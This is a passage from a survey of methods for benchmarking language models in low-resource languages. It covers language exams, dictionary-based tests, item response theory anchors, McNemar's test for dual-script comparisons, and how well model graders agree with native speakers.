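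Other benchmarks could easily copy one of MSQA's controls. Chen and colleagues translated the questions into English to check whether the benchmark merely tested facts from the English-language web. The score rose only from 21.1 to 25.5, and an audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The small rise also suggests that most failures came from missing knowledge rather than trouble reading the questions.

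### Language examinations

A factual test in Luxembourgish measures knowledge of facts as well as of the language. Lothritz and Cabot (2025) focused on the language in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, giving 45 models 630 questions from the national language institute's examinations at six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient). The questions cover vocabulary, grammar, reading and transcripts of conversations.

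A native speaker converted all the open questions to multiple choice, so models cannot lose points for unusual spelling, but the test no longer measures whether they can write. In one grammar question, for example, the model has to choose the right form of "frozen" in a sentence about skating on ponds. The options are *zougefruer*, *zougefruerene*, *zougefruerenen* and *zougefréieren*.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.3% at A1 and 68.9% at C2. The mid-sized models did strangely badly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 21.2% at A1, while the smaller 8B version scored 56.7%. Mixtral 8x7B got no questions right at four of the six levels, although guessing would almost certainly have got some right. These models probably failed to answer in the required form, since the scoring rejected any output that did not clearly match one option.

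Lothritz and Cabot then tested whether exam scores predicted how well the models wrote. Each model wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions of 300 Wikipedia articles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them. The table shows how these grades correlated with the models' exam scores. "Adequacy" means similarity to a human-written reference.

| Writing task | Small models (22) | Mid-sized models (15) | Large models (8) | All 45 |
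|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, grammar | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Description, adequacy | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Headline, grammar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Headline, adequacy | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Across all the models, examination scores explain at most 15% of the variation in writing scores (0.385²). The correlations are higher within most size groups because the mid-sized models wrote much better than their examination results suggested. Lothritz and Cabot conclude that the examinations can predict writing ability to a degree, which seems fair for small models. For large ones, the examinations barely predicted headline quality, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

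The design costs little where an institute already sets examinations and will share them. It is unavailable for languages without such an institute.

### Tests built from a dictionary

Many languages without official examinations have a dictionary. Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026), in *LLM Probe*, used one to make a test of Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. They scanned the dictionary, corrected the text, added entries from other sources and labelled each word's part of speech, gender and number. The resulting dataset has 7,234 pairs of English and Tigrinya words or phrases. Two linguists independently labelled 500 pairs and agreed on 91% to 96% of the labels, depending on the feature.

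In one proposed test, models had to match words with their translations, name parts of speech, identify grammatical features and translate from English. Such a test can show, for example, that a model confuses nouns with verbs, which a score on school questions cannot. It also avoids questions about foreign culture. But it tests words mostly out of context, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can understand a paragraph.

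The matching task mainly measured whether a model followed the required format, not whether it knew Tigrinya. The prompt gave the model both the English word and its Tigrinya translation and asked it to write them with an arrow in between. Five of the eight models scored 100% and the other three scored less than 1%, including mT5-large, which did best on all the other tasks.

Teklehaymanot and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which normally compares sequences of up to four words, but the average Tigrinya entry has only 1.37 words. Checking each output against a list of accepted translations for that entry would be more suitable.

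### Linking native and parallel tests

Native tests use questions written in each language, which fit the language but differ in difficulty, so scores are hard to compare across languages. Parallel tests make scores comparable by using the same questions in every language, but the translations can contain errors.

M-GATE uses one task of each kind, and Burkert and colleagues compare languages only on the parallel one. They also leave out languages with competing scripts or spellings, such as Kurdish. This avoids marking valid spellings wrong, but it excludes the languages where spelling causes the most trouble.

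Human scores can help compare a model's results on tests written separately in each language. Suppose a model scores 70% in one language and 55% in another, while speakers of those languages average 90% and 70%. The model reaches 78% of the human score in the first language and 79% in the second, so its lower score in the second probably reflects harder questions. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of speakers are similar, so it fails if one group consists of university students and the other of people who left school at 14. Recruiting suitable groups makes this one of the most expensive designs.

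Another method uses anchor questions, which keep about the same relative difficulty in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied it to MGSM and Global MMLU. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

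Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Dhar and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, using answers from just over 100 models. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. If the anchors are 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, the general effect of the language is 0.8 units. If another question is 2.0 units harder in Swahili, the remaining 1.2 units are specific to that question. They would lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 23%.

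On average, 48.3% of the other MGSM questions and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU became significantly harder or easier relative to English. The highest shares were 63% for Swahili and Telugu on MGSM and 69% for Swahili on Global MMLU. Translators can use such results to decide which questions to check first. Some of the shifts on MGSM may come from the translation errors and number formats that Peter and colleagues found.

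The method cannot detect a fault that affects every question equally. If a translation is clumsy throughout, the anchor questions become harder too, and the effect looks like a general weakness of the models in that language. The study also used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may find different questions difficult.

Dhar and colleagues tested only translated benchmarks, but native tests could also use anchors. For example, a Korean test and a Swahili one could include the same 50 carefully translated questions. The shared questions would have to test the same ability as the native ones, because a model's skill in arithmetic does little to predict its knowledge of Korean law. But in Global MMLU, science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects, so the most stable anchors may be the least suitable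 for a test of culture.

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, combined native content with a parallel test. They wrote 296 questions from community sources about the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria, and asked each one in both English and Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option for 99.0% of the questions in English but only 46.1% in Igbo. This gap does not necessarily mean that the model knew the culture but could not read Igbo well.

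On a sample of 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but a native speaker judged only 2.3% of its explanations fully correct. The models may have picked the right options by ruling out implausible ones. For six of the eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, the written answers' marks for cultural accuracy did not fall significantly when the prompts included Igbo, because they were already very low in English.

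### Comparing answers question by question

When a model answers the same questions twice, as in a dual-script test such as TUMLU, comparing only the two totals discards information. Suppose that a model answers 500 questions in two scripts, with these results:

| | Right in second script | Wrong in second script |
|---|---|---|
| Right in first script | 300 | 40 |
| Wrong in first script | 20 | 140 |

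The model scores 340 out of 500 (68%) in the first script and 320 (64%) in the second, a gap of 4 points. The 440 questions with the same result in both scripts say nothing about which script is easier. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If script made no difference, about 30 of these would favour each side. The test statistic is

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 = 6.67

The *p*-value is about 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one test in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 7 points. An analysis that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a *p*-value of about 0.18 and could miss the effect.

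The same gap can be much weaker evidence. If the model answered 140 questions correctly only in the first script and 120 only in the second, the gap would still be 4 points, but the statistic would be 400/260 = 1.54 and the *p*-value about 0.21. Researchers should therefore publish these two counts as well as the totals, since they can calculate them from the answers they already have.

The test can detect very small effects when nearly all the changes go one way. Uzor and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they report a significant drop from English prompts to mixed English and Igbo ones, with a statistic of 5.14. Seven answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right would produce this value, since (7 − 1)²/7 ≈ 5.14.

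A statistically significant result does not explain the gap, and running many tests produces false positives. With 20 models and 10 languages, about ten of the 200 comparisons would have a *p*-value below 0.05 even if script never mattered. Some answers also change because models vary from one attempt to the next, so script did not cause every change among the 60 questions. Asking every question twice in the same script gives a baseline for this variation.

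### Model graders in low-resource languages

Open-ended questions avoid the weaknesses of multiple choice, but someone has to grade the answers. Many researchers use a language model because native speakers cost more and take longer. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used a model as the grader in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 checked the model's grades against human grades or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight reported no check, and three of those eight graded answers in low-resource languages.

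Checking a grader properly requires more than counting how often it agrees with a person. Suppose that two graders each accept 95% of answers at random. They will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²) without reading anything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* describes this problem in multilingual safety tests, where the 2026 study found that graders gave most answers the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

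kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance, as with the two random graders.

Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with a native speaker's on 1,238 answers about Igbo culture. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for the quality of the language but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini gave much higher marks. Some of the tested models produced nonsense in Igbo, which any grader can recognise, and this may have raised the agreement on language. Only one person graded the answers, so some of the disagreement on accuracy could reflect that person's strictness.

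In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, graders agreed least with native speakers on correct use of the language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports correlations with native speakers of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, the last of which was not statistically significant. On that criterion, the graders ranked the basic GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a much newer Russian model, while native speakers did the opposite.

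Model graders can also be too harsh. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model grader is too generous and subtract a fixed amount from its scores.

A model can grade consistently without grading accurately. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) used a model to mark and categorise passages in AI-generated stories. When the model repeated the task, its choices of passage matched its earlier ones with an average F1 of 0.78. Its F1 against human annotations was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa when passages had to match exactly, and 0.20 and 0.17 when partial overlap counted. The human annotators also agreed with one another less than the model agreed with itself, so the task was hard for people too.

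A grader that works in one language may fail in a related one. Chung and Freienthal (*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, 2026) generated customer-support dialogues with the same settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and the graders did not rank models consistently across the three languages. Chung and Freienthal attribute this to the grading, but the same settings may also have produced better text in one language than in another. The wording of the grader's instructions also matters. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the grader and the prompting method in each language.

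Giving the grader an easier task helps. MSQA's grader only checks whether an answer contains the known correct one, allowing for different spellings and transliterations. It may still favour its own answers, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the grader and the top-scoring model. M-GATE's graders read only English, and Burkert and colleagues found that these graders agreed with one another more than the professional annotators did. On average, the graders favoured models from their own companies by only 0.025 points on a five-point scale, and most of this bias came from Google's grader.

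When a grader has to judge text in a low-resource language, native speakers can mark a random sample of the answers to correct the grader's average score. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 81% and a native speaker accepts 62%. Subtracting this 19-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 61% for the full set. Each tested model needs its own sample because the grader may overrate some models more than others, as the Bashkir rankings suggest.

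### The September 2026 pledge

In September 2026, 60 organisations, including leading AI companies, government ministries and charitable foundations, announced a shared goal of enabling the estimated 3.4 billion speakers of languages that current AI models serve poorly to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) lists four areas of joint work, including "tracking progress honestly" with assessments and benchmarks that measure real gains.

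The signatories have therefore committed to evaluation as a group. But Gibson's report does not specify which organisation must build or pay for a benchmark, which languages it must cover, how it should be designed or when results must be published. Without these details, a signatory could claim progress from a higher average score on a translated test, even if its model still wrote badly in most of the languages.

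### Choosing a design

The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The table includes two designs from earlier sections, variant-aware scoring and orthographic obfuscation.

| Question | Suitable design | Main cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the script change the score? | Dual-script test with McNemar's test | Needs an accurate conversion; does not separate script from training text |
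| Is the model losing points only for its spelling? | Strict and variant-aware scoring side by side | Native speakers must check the accepted spellings |
| In which of two languages does a model do better? | Parallel test with human-checked translations and anchor questions | Needs answers from many models; misses faults that affect every question |
| Which model best suits speakers of one language? | Native test with open answers on topics they care about | Expensive to write and mark; scores are not comparable between languages |
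| Does a model know the grammar and vocabulary? | Language examination, or a dictionary-based test if none exists | Weak evidence about writing |
| Does a model lack the facts or the language? | Native questions asked in both the original language and English | Needs a good English translation; multiple choice can exaggerate knowledge |
| Can a model work out rules from a few examples? | Puzzles with orthographic obfuscation | Specialists must design the disguises; says little about everyday use |
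| Is a family of models improving in one language? | The same native test, kept private and repeated | Needs the same grader and instructions each time |
| Can a model replace human markers? | Comparison with several native speakers on a random sample | Needs repeating for each language and type of task |
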